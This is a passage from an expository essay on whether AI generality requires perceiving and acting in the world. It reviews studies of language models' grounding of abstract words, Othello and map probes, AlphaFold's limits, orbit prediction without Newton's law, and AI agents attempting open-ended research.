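Whether newer models have caught up depends on how they are tested. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with two methods from psychology. The study focused mainly on abstract words such as "justice", which name things nobody can point to. According to one influential theory, people understand such words through remembered scenes, feelings and dealings with others.

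In the first method, the model lists four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. A separate LLM, whose accuracy the researchers had checked against human coders, sorted the answers into four categories: perception and action, inner states and emotion, social matters, and verbal association. Chlapanis and colleagues could then test whether the words that draw many emotional answers from people also draw many from a model, and do the same for the other three categories.

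Language models mostly don't associate abstract words with the same things people do. In one experiment, no model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas the answers of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 other abstract words, the correlations were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned perception and action about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models' answers were much more like one another's than like people's.

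The human figures are based on group averages, and one person would agree with a group less closely. If each group had twenty people, a correlation of 0.97 between groups would imply about 0.77 between a typical individual and a group, which is still twice the best model's figure. Translation may also explain part of the gap in the first experiment, since the human participants had answered about German words, but the gap in the second experiment was nearly as large.

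The second method, which asked models directly how strongly they relate each of 751 nouns to colour, touch, emotion, morality and ten other dimensions, produced a very different result. The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better with this method.

So the models have much of the relevant information, but when they answer freely they don't use it as people do. Someone who has read a great deal about wine but never drunk any might do the same. If you asked her what an aged Riesling can smell of, she could tell you petrol, but if you asked what Riesling brought to mind, she would probably start with the Rhine and the grape. The comparison between the two methods is imperfect because they used different sets of words, and abstract words may be harder.

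Chlapanis and colleagues also found signs of this information inside two small Gemma models from Google. Some features (recurring patterns of activity inside the models) correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 on most dimensions. When the researchers amplified the feature for social content, the model listed more social properties. The models' own ratings matched people's much less closely on the sensory dimensions than on most others, a weakness Xu and colleagues had also found in 2023.

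They doubt that more text will close the gap in free listing, because a model that predicts words from other words will favour verbal associations. Assistants' later training may also contribute to the gap, since raters have little reason to reward a chatbot for bringing up awe when a user asks about art. Free listing has no right answers, so a low correlation shows that models work differently from people, but not that there are problems they can't solve.

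### Human-like structure from prediction alone

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, conclude that important aspects of human concepts emerge from predicting text, with no contact with the real world. This seems to contradict the title of the other paper, by Xu and colleagues. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used only models that had been pre-trained and not trained further, so human raters could not have supplied the missing knowledge.

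The researchers gave each model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the intended word 89% of the time. The researchers took the internal vector each model formed just before answering and treated it as the model's concept of the thing described. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words such as "bat".

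These vectors predicted many human judgments. Their predictions for features such as the speed or size of animals correlated with people's ratings above 0.5 in 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature, with a median correlation of 0.82. The vectors also predicted part of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects, including some activity in the visual cortex.

In another test, people had seen pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. The vectors predicted their choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would succeed 33.3% of the time, and even a perfect predictor could reach only 67.7%, because people disagree with one another. The model therefore covered

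$$\frac{52.4 - 33.3}{67.7 - 33.3} = 0.56$$

of the distance between guessing and the best possible score. Simple word vectors covered 0.30. The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that text-trained models capture much of what people know but are weakest on what people perceive. Xu, Zhang and colleagues looked mostly at how concepts are related, for instance that a cheetah is an animal and faster than a cow, and people write about such relations constantly. Xu and colleagues asked separately about each sense and each part of the body, which exposed the gaps. The finding about structure is also limited because, as the researchers concede, a model doesn't necessarily use these vectors when it writes ordinary text. The contrast between rating and listing would lead one to expect this.

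### A board inside a network

A critic could say that a word vector only summarises which words occur together, however well it matches human judgments. The Othello experiments are the best evidence that prediction can produce something more like a model of a situation. In Othello, a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips the whole row, so anyone who has only a list of moves must work out the colour of every disc.

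Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, without the rules or any picture of the board. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time afterwards. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

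They then looked for the board with a probe, a smaller program that learns to read a fact from a network's internal activity. A simple probe, which only adds up weighted activity, misread more than 20% of the squares. A more flexible probe misread 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. As *Agentic Large Language Models* warns, a flexible probe may do the computing itself, so this result alone couldn't show that the network had worked out the board.

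*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the simple probe had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Since the players take turns, a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so there is no constant signal for "black" that a simple probe could detect. A simple probe for "mine" and "yours" reads the board well. When researchers alter this information, the network's predicted moves change to match, which shows that the network uses it.

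More recent work sets a stricter standard for probes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that a probe's score means little until one knows what could be predicted without the network. He measures a "floor", the score available from simple facts about the input, and a "ceiling", the best score that the full input allows:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe's score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

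If a probe scores 0.6 where the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, it has recovered only a quarter of what the network could have added. With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, the same score means it has recovered 83%. Garg revisited four influential probing studies, including the work on Othello and a study of geography, using a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

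Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy. Researchers still dispute how completely the networks understand the game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites an analysis that found the Othello network's world model was fragmented. It also cites other work in which models predicted sequences well without having learned the rules that generated them. An experiment with planetary orbits raises the same doubt about models' grasp of physics.

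Othello also makes the task unusually easy in one respect, because a list of moves determines the position of every disc. A good enough learner can therefore recover the whole board from the moves, whereas no amount of text determines exactly how a wet rope feels in the hand.

### Maps and timelines

The best-known evidence about the real world comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who probed the Llama-2 models for the locations of places and the dates of historical figures. Such probes are usually scored by $R^2$, the share of the variation that a prediction explains, where a perfect prediction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. According to Barenholtz, the probes reached 0.88 to 0.91 for latitude and longitude and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics, and called the results basic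 ingredients of a world model.

Barenholtz ran the same test on much simpler systems. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it, and represents "San Francisco" as the average of "San" and "Francisco". Wikipedia2Vec also has fixed vectors, but it gives each Wikipedia article its own, so two towns with the same name have separate vectors.

| System | Latitude / longitude ($R^2$) | Typical error in location | Year of death ($R^2$) |
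|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Even these high scores could come from country information alone. A system that had only each place's country, and always guessed the middle of the known places there, would score 0.96 or more. Llama-2 gets the country of most places right but orders places within a country poorly (a correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), although a map should do this well. When Barenholtz trained the probes on all continents but one and tested them on the continent left out, every system did worse than always guessing that continent's average location.

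The last test is demanding, because a probe trained without African examples may fail to detect a map that the model does contain. Llama-2's typical error is also less than a third of Wikipedia2Vec's, even though Wikipedia2Vec is given the identity of the place each name refers to. So Barenholtz claims only that a successful probe can't establish that LLMs have internal models of the world, not that they have none.

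His criticism counts against a claim about what LLMs build, but it strengthens the case that language carries facts about the world. Counting which words occur near each other, ignoring their order, recovers about half the variation in where places are. The same evidence indicates that text carries more information about which country a town is in than about whether it is north or south of the next one, which people write about much less.

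### Colour without sight

People blind from birth show how much people can learn about something they have never perceived. Reports of what they know about colour seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that blind people understand colour concepts much as sighted people do, while Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that blind people's knowledge of colour differs markedly. Two studies by Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University show how both can be true.

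In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny had people order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour. The blind people's answers suggested that they worked out an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. Knowing that a bat is a mammal, for instance, is a good reason to think it has fur. If they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words.

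Bedny's group studied colour in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they gave similar reasons. Both groups also drew similar conclusions about invented objects they had never heard of before. The blind participants thus lacked some facts about colour but understood why things have the colours they do.

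Text-trained models have nearly the opposite advantage. The phrase "yellow banana" appears in a model's training text far more often than any blind person has heard it, so the model has plenty of the facts that blind people sometimes miss. It can't work out the colours in a particular photograph from these facts, which may be why colour still showed the largest gap when Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared models with people's judgments of pictures.

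Blind people also have touch, hearing, smell and movement, which a text-trained model lacks. Xu and colleagues note that touch and sensations from inside the body overlap with what sighted people know by sight. A blind child learns the shape of a banana with her hands and learns what ripeness is from its softness and taste. When she hears that it also turns from green to yellow, she can connect this to a fruit she already knows. She can ask why the colour changes and get an answer about the banana she is holding. She also knows from experience that one sense can detect what another misses, as when a cup feels hot but makes no sound.

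Harnad points out that blind people understand talk of colour through words they have already grounded in other ways, which limits what these studies can show about AI. Language and reasoning can make up for much of what one missing sense would have taught, at least in people whose other senses work. No human case shows whether language and reasoning could make up for the lack of every sense. An assistant trained on images is in a different position, since it has learned from pictures of many things but has never handled any of them.

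## What scientific prediction models show

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from measurements of physical molecules rather than from people's writing about them. It is extremely good at this task and can do almost nothing else. Models like it therefore help to separate two questions that the argument from missing contact treats as one: whether a system's data come from the physical world, and how general the system is.

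### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, is slow and sometimes fails.

AlphaFold 2 starts from the protein's sequence, searches databases for related sequences in other organisms, and lines them up so that matching positions share a column. Comparing the columns gives clues about the protein's shape. Suppose position 12 has a positive charge and position 47 a negative one in most species, the charges are reversed in some others, and the two positions almost never have the same charge. They probably touch in the folded protein, where like charges would repel each other. A chain of 200 amino acids has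 19,900 pairs of positions. The network combines clues from all of them, sometimes with the measured shapes of related proteins, and outputs coordinates for the atoms.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) explain that it relies less on related sequences and produces coordinates by diffusion. In diffusion, the network starts with randomly placed atoms and moves them in small steps towards a plausible arrangement.

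Training compares the predicted coordinates with measured ones and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. AlphaFold 2's exact training set is not public, but OpenFold, which has the same architecture and similar accuracy, learned from more than 130,000 protein chains, according to Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*.

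The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation:

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom $i$. If three atoms of a four-atom molecule are 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) out of place and the fourth is 3 ångströms out, the RMSD is $\sqrt{12/4} = 1.73$ ångströms. Researchers usually count an RMSD below 2 ångströms as correct. By this standard, AlphaFold 3 correctly placed about 81% of the small molecules in a common test, without information about where on the protein they bind. The best earlier result was 38%.

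### Physical data and a single task

AlphaFold's data are closer to the physical world than a language model's, because an X-ray pattern depends on where the atoms are, not on what anyone believes about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory implies that AlphaFold's internal states should also have referential grounding, because training kept the ones that helped it match real proteins. Yet AlphaFold can't explain what a protein is for or plan an experiment. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that by August 2026 the system had largely accomplished the task its developers built it for.

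Data from the world are therefore not enough to make a system general. The variety of what a system has to predict better explains its breadth. People write about law, cookery and proteins, so a system that predicts text has to learn something about each. A system that predicts atomic coordinates needs to learn only about molecules, however many measurements it is trained on.

AlphaFold's narrowness is consistent with the argument from missing contact, which is only that contact is necessary for human-like generality. AlphaFold also never acts on a protein and gets data on the result. But its narrowness is evidence against the simpler idea that developers could make language models general just by adding recordings from cameras and other sensors.

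### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A model can even predict physical events almost perfectly without learning the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, compare this with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions but didn't explain the motion. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws that also solved other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could make the same step:

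1. They used Newton's laws to simulate planets moving around stars, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. This gave them 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system.
2. They trained a network of the type used in LLMs to predict the next position. On new solar systems its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.
3. They trained the network further to output the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor.
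4. They repeated this for the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's outputs followed.

Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The search instead found formulas such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five didn't include distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly led to the correct law every time.

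The inverse-square law itself helps to explain how a network could predict so well without it. Take a planet on a circular orbit. Its distance from the star never changes, so neither does the strength of the pull, and it moves through the same angle $\theta$ in each interval. Its next position follows from the last two:

$$\text{next} = 2\cos\theta \times \text{current} - \text{previous}$$

If the planet moves 60° per interval, $2\cos\theta$ is 1. From the positions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the rule correctly gives the next position as (−0.5, 0.87). The rule has no term for force. It would work equally well if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, because any steady pull towards the centre can keep a planet on a circle.

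The inverse-square law appears only when one compares orbits. A planet four times as far from the same star takes eight times as long to go round. Acceleration on a circle is $4\pi^2 r/T^2$, where $T$ is the time for one orbit, so the outer planet's acceleration is $4/64$, or $1/4^2$, of the inner planet's. A network that works out the angle separately for each orbit, from the first few positions, doesn't need to make this comparison. Elliptical orbits need a more complicated rule, but geometry is enough for them too.

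The test is also harder than it looks, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects its path. Gravitational force is proportional to that mass, and acceleration is force divided by it, so the mass cancels out. A network that gets only positions therefore has little information about the mass when it has to output the force. The comparison model didn't have this problem. But this can't fully explain the failure, because the data included the distance to the star and most of the recovered laws left it out.

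Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They took networks that could already predict moves and trained them to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Earlier probing studies had shown that such networks contain a lot of information about the board, but Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that the networks don't readily use all of it when they learn a new task.

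### How the training affects the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. They simulated planets again, with three changes.

The first concerned the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token. At the start of training, the network's vectors for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, and even after training the vectors turned a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, but small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. So they also added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors.

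With these two changes the network predicted orbits better, but it still did so by fitting ellipses. The third change was to let it see only the last two positions instead of 100. For short intervals of length $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give

$$\text{next} \approx 2 \times \text{current} - \text{previous} + \text{acceleration} \times (\Delta t)^2$$

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a network given only two has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration. Liu and colleagues then used simple probes to look for two kinds of information inside the networks.

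| Positions the network could see | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

A standard network can therefore represent force. But the network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's laws need only two. Their task was also easier because every star had the same mass and the planets' masses didn't matter.

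They suggest that a network that represents force would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation. They did not repeat the test that the original network had failed, which was to learn a new task from a few examples. They also point out that a probe finds force only if someone thinks to look for it, whereas Newton did not know in advance to look for force.

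### Altered binding sites

Chemists use protein models to design drugs, so it matters whether these models have learned how atoms attract and repel each other or mainly reproduce known structures. Masters and colleagues tested this with a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They replaced the eleven amino acids that touch the ATP and gave the altered sequence to four models, including AlphaFold 3. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often the ATP would stay in place.

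| Replacement for the eleven amino acids | Time bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All put the ATP in the binding site |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All left it in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two left it entirely in the site, and the others still favoured the site |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | They left it in the site with little change |

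Some predictions put different atoms in the same place, which is physically impossible. The glycine result is weaker evidence than the others because the simulation suggests that ATP would still bind fairly often. Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes (proteins with small molecules attached). After each kind of change, the model made the same prediction for more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly.

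The models did respond to some changes. As Masters and colleagues gradually blocked the points where a sugar molecule forms bonds, AlphaFold 3 moved the molecule further out of its site. Much of the failure may come from the models' inputs. After eleven replacements, a database search will probably still return the same related sequences and known structures, so most of the network's input is unchanged.

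### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two different folds, often when they meet another molecule. A system that had learned which arrangements of atoms are stable should find both. Chakravarty and colleagues tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 such proteins, most of whose structures were probably in its training data. In more than 280,000 attempts, AlphaFold found both folds for 32 of them, or 35%. In about 280,000 further attempts, it succeeded with one of seven fold-switching proteins from outside the training data.

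AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also tended to favour shapes that nobody has observed over correct alternative folds. An independent method had found evidence of both folds in the related sequences of 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold 2 missed at least one fold in 35 of these. AlphaFold can still be useful for ordinary proteins, since its developers built it to give a good structure for a sequence, not to list every possible structure. But these failures make it unlikely that it succeeds with ordinary proteins because it has learned the general physics of folding.

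### Familiar pockets and new molecules

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on ordinary proteins, rather than unusual ones such as altered or fold-switching proteins. It used 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that became public only after the models' training data ended, and measured how closely each resembled something in that data. The models' accuracy rose steadily with this resemblance. They usually found the right pocket in the protein but often positioned an unfamiliar molecule incorrectly within it.

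Adding more training data or rules based on physics didn't help much. Boltz-2, a newer model, was trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries but did no better on complexes unlike its training data. Another model used rules based on physics to guide its predictions, which removed most of the impossible arrangements but didn't improve its results on unfamiliar complexes.

A larger test on a single protein gave more encouraging results. For *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) used structures they had measured but not published, showing how hundreds of molecules bind to a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of 489 molecules correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional physics-based program. AlphaFold 3's accuracy didn't depend on how closely a molecule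 resembled those in its training data.

The two findings are compatible. Up to 326 structures of the same protein bound to other molecules were already public, so the pocket was already known even when the molecule was new. Škrinjar and colleagues' measure covers both the pocket and the molecule's position in it. AlphaFold 3 also did badly when the molecule changed the protein's shape. One such change opens a loop beside the pocket, and AlphaFold 3 missed it in all 20 cases. So it can do much more than look up stored answers, but its successes still depend heavily on known structures.

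The newest models may generalize better. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, claims that its system IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the complexes in Škrinjar and colleagues' test that are least like the training data. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports a success rate of 50%, more than 26 percentage points above AlphaFold 3's. IsoDDE also located a hidden binding site on the protein cereblon from its sequence alone, matching a recent experiment. Researchers had assumed for 15 years that cereblon had only one binding site.

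Nobody outside the company can yet check how much of this comes from better generalisation and how much from better data. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that no one has independently replicated the results. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, describes IsoDDE as fully proprietary and reports that several open models now roughly match AlphaFold 3 on standard tests. If the claims hold up, specialised training can overcome some of the weaknesses that Škrinjar and colleagues found, though IsoDDE would still work only on molecules.

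### Novel, superhuman and general

Some observers hold that any AI performance has at most two of three qualities: it is novel and useful, it exceeds what people can do, and it reflects understanding that applies across many domains. AlphaFold's predictions have the first two but not the third. A chatbot can write a poem on any topic using only words that begin with "m", and do it faster than any person, but the poem is rarely interesting.

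Research is a good test of this observation because it requires novelty and draws on many skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that LLMs adopt and the other on how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

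The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas much like the original authors', then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

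The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The graders found a few minor results interesting, and one gave a paper 3 out of 4 for originality. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems, so they are less likely to be specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

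These agents had breadth without superhuman results, as the observation predicts, but mathematics fits it less well. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in Kirgis and colleagues' second run, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been unsolved for decades. If so, a broadly capable model has produced a new result beyond what people had achieved. The same model did poorly on an open-ended research question, where it had no exact way to check its progress.

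The observation therefore looks false if it means that no *system* can have all three qualities. It is harder to test if it is about single performances, because one result shows little about how widely the underlying understanding applies.

Other cases are hard to classify because it is unclear who deserves the credit. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The same month, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people had chosen what to study and gathered important evidence before Claude contributed. The result could still be new and valuable, but it would be weak evidence that Claude can make discoveries without such help.

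### General models that run narrow ones

A general model doesn't have to predict protein shapes itself if it can run AlphaFold. Companies already build such combinations. Isomorphic Labs (November 2026) described IsoDDE as a set of simulation models that the company combines with agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". This combination resembles the collection of specialised components that Goldfeder and colleagues expect.

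Whether a combined system is general depends mostly on the component that chooses which method to use. Suppose a laboratory has 100 familiar complexes and 100 unfamiliar ones. A fast, narrow model is right about 80% of the familiar complexes and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, while a slow simulation is right about 60% of both.

| Method | Correct predictions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Always use the narrow model | 100 |
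| Always use the simulation | 120 |
| Use the narrow model for familiar complexes and the simulation for the rest | 140 |
| Make the opposite choice each time | 80 |

The last two rows have the same tools, so the difference between them comes entirely from knowing when to trust those tools. A longer list of tools wouldn't provide that knowledge. A program that sent every protein question to AlphaFold would accept the impossible predictions for altered binding sites along with the good ones.

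The narrow model's own confidence scores help somewhat. In Kim and colleagues' test, a randomly chosen correct prediction by AlphaFold 3 had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 76% of the time. But Chakravarty and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's scores favoured incorrect predictions for fold-switching proteins. A good chooser would have to recognise such a protein, distrust the score and look for other evidence, as an experienced biologist would.

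If a general model can use narrow models as tools across many fields, there is little reason to deny the combination is general. People rely on tools too, and using AlphaFold doesn't make a biologist a narrow specialist. But the combination would get its range from the general model and much of its accuracy from the narrow ones. It would also fail wherever no suitable tool existed and the general model couldn't build one.

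In the cases above, people still supplied much of the rest of the inquiry, including the question. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions that experts already considered worth answering. Vafa and colleagues asked their network for force because Newton had shown that force was the quantity to look for. Choosing a good question requires a sense of what an answer would be worth. The agents tended to settle for the weakest of their ideas, which suggests that they lacked that sense.

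People also made the measurements used to train and test these models. AlphaFold's training data came from decades of laboratory work, and Kim and colleagues could test the models only because their team had determined about 1,000 new structures with X-rays. A model can suggest which molecule to measure next, but someone or something has to make the molecule and put it in the X-ray beam. Isomorphic Labs has its own models and still employs chemists and other drug researchers.

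The final check is the hardest part to replace with prediction. In mathematics a computer can do it, which may be why general models have had some of their greatest successes there. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected any paper, because neither paper was good enough to accept. For a drug, the check is whether it helps patients without harming them, and Isomorphic Labs had not begun its first clinical trial when it described its agents in November.

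## Whether generality requires perceiving and acting in the world

The argument from missing contact depends on the stronger reading of premise 2, that no system could be as general as a person unless it had perceived and handled things itself. Defenders of this reading appeal to the meaning of "general", to the way learned patterns fail in new conditions, and to what it takes to learn about causes.

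### Physical tasks in the definition of "general"

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, then a doctoral student in computer science, defines a true AGI as one that is general across all domains, including problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. Spiegel holds that no system of symbols can fully represent such problems. For example, two people can play Othello entirely with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. A system that only manipulates symbols would therefore not meet his definition.

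If generality is measured by what one person could learn to do, it includes tasks involving knots and cars. A text-only model can't untie a knot, so by that standard it lacks the generality of human intelligence. But this doesn't show that the gap affects anything else, such as whether the system could become a competent tax lawyer. Bakshi tries to extend the point to law by arguing that an agent whose symbols have no connection to the shared world couldn't be a witness or a party to a contract. Witnesses do have to have seen the event, but lawyers usually cross-examine them without having seen it.

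The definition also combines abilities that a person can have separately. To fix a car that won't start, someone has to work out which part has failed, decide what to do about it, and make the repair. A retired mechanic with bad arthritis could do the first two over the phone while her grandson did the third, and nobody would think her less intelligent for needing his help. An AI assistant that accepts photographs can attempt the mechanic's role, so one could test its grasp of cars by counting how often people who followed its instructions got the engine running. The abilities are harder to separate when untangling knots, because few people could talk a stranger through a bad tangle.

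The forum post *AGI is Here* concedes that Claude and ChatGPT can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributes this to their harnesses rather than the models. Its author is confident that the current models could do it after a few weeks and "some advances in robotics", perhaps using millions of tokens. This may be right about the planning, but the argument depends mostly on the advances in robotics. Spreading peanut butter requires constantly adjusting the pressure on a knife, and robot arms don't come with that skill. Another network would have to supply it, and then the combined system would deserve the credit.

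However, Spiegel's claim about symbols is too strong. A robot's computer receives camera images as numbers and sends out movement commands as numbers, so everything between the lens and the motor is symbol manipulation in a broad sense. Physical problems require sensors and motors, but that doesn't mean they require anything besides computation in between. His point about information is stronger, because no description of a kitchen contains everything a cook learns by looking and touching.

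He also doubts that developers can solve the problem by joining separate modules for text, images and movement. One picture can have many correct captions, and many movements can carry out one instruction, so training a model to represent matched pairs similarly loses much of the detail. He prefers a single perception system that reads text the same way it sees everything else, and a single action system for both writing and handling objects. This is a prediction about which design will work, and it gives no reason to think that a system without a body must be less general in domains where a body isn't used.

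### Patterns that fail in new conditions

The argument from extrapolation tries to show why generality would require perceiving and acting in the world. A system that has learned which symbols go together may answer well as long as the world resembles its data. When conditions change, those correlations break down, and the system has nothing else to rely on because it has never dealt with the things the symbols refer to.

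Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, suggests that robust general intelligence may require "ontic grounding". A system has this grounding when its environment acts directly on its internal states, so that errors in them threaten its survival or its goals. For example, a bacterium that mistakes poison for sugar may die, and a person who misunderstands "fire" may get burned. Ishita argues that an LLM faces no such consequence when it makes a false statement, and that at most its parameters are adjusted.

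A simple case supports part of the argument. Suppose a learner knows only about pebbles, anchors, corks and feathers. The rule "heavy things sink and light things float" fits them all, and so does the correct rule, which compares an object's density with that of water. The weight rule fails for a pin, which is light but sinks, and for a 50,000-tonne ship, which floats. If such cases make up 2% of the data, the weight rule is still right 98% of the time, and training puts little pressure on the learner to replace it. The Gradient argues that a network will probably not learn a world model if something easier to learn also lets it predict the next token. Its example is a network trained on Othello that used the rule "if B4 hasn't been played before A4, B4 is empty", which doesn't hold in every game.

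But a child who has dropped every pebble and cork in the house into the bath can also come to believe that heavy things sink, so handling the objects doesn't prevent the mistake. She needs a wider range of cases, and she is more likely to read about the weight of a steel ship than to feel it. Evidence from AlphaFold and the network that predicted orbits without a law of gravity supports the same diagnosis. Both failed when the task changed, and neither had learned from text, so reliance on text can't explain their failures.

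Text can also push a learner beyond word patterns. Spiegel points out that an LLM could learn to reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" with a special rule about those two words, without understanding that fridges are bigger than apples. But 10,000 nouns for objects form about 100 million ordered pairs, and people have written about very few of them. A system that stored a rough size for each noun would need only 10,000 facts and could judge pairs that were not in its training text. If a model handles unusual pairs well, it has probably learned something about size.

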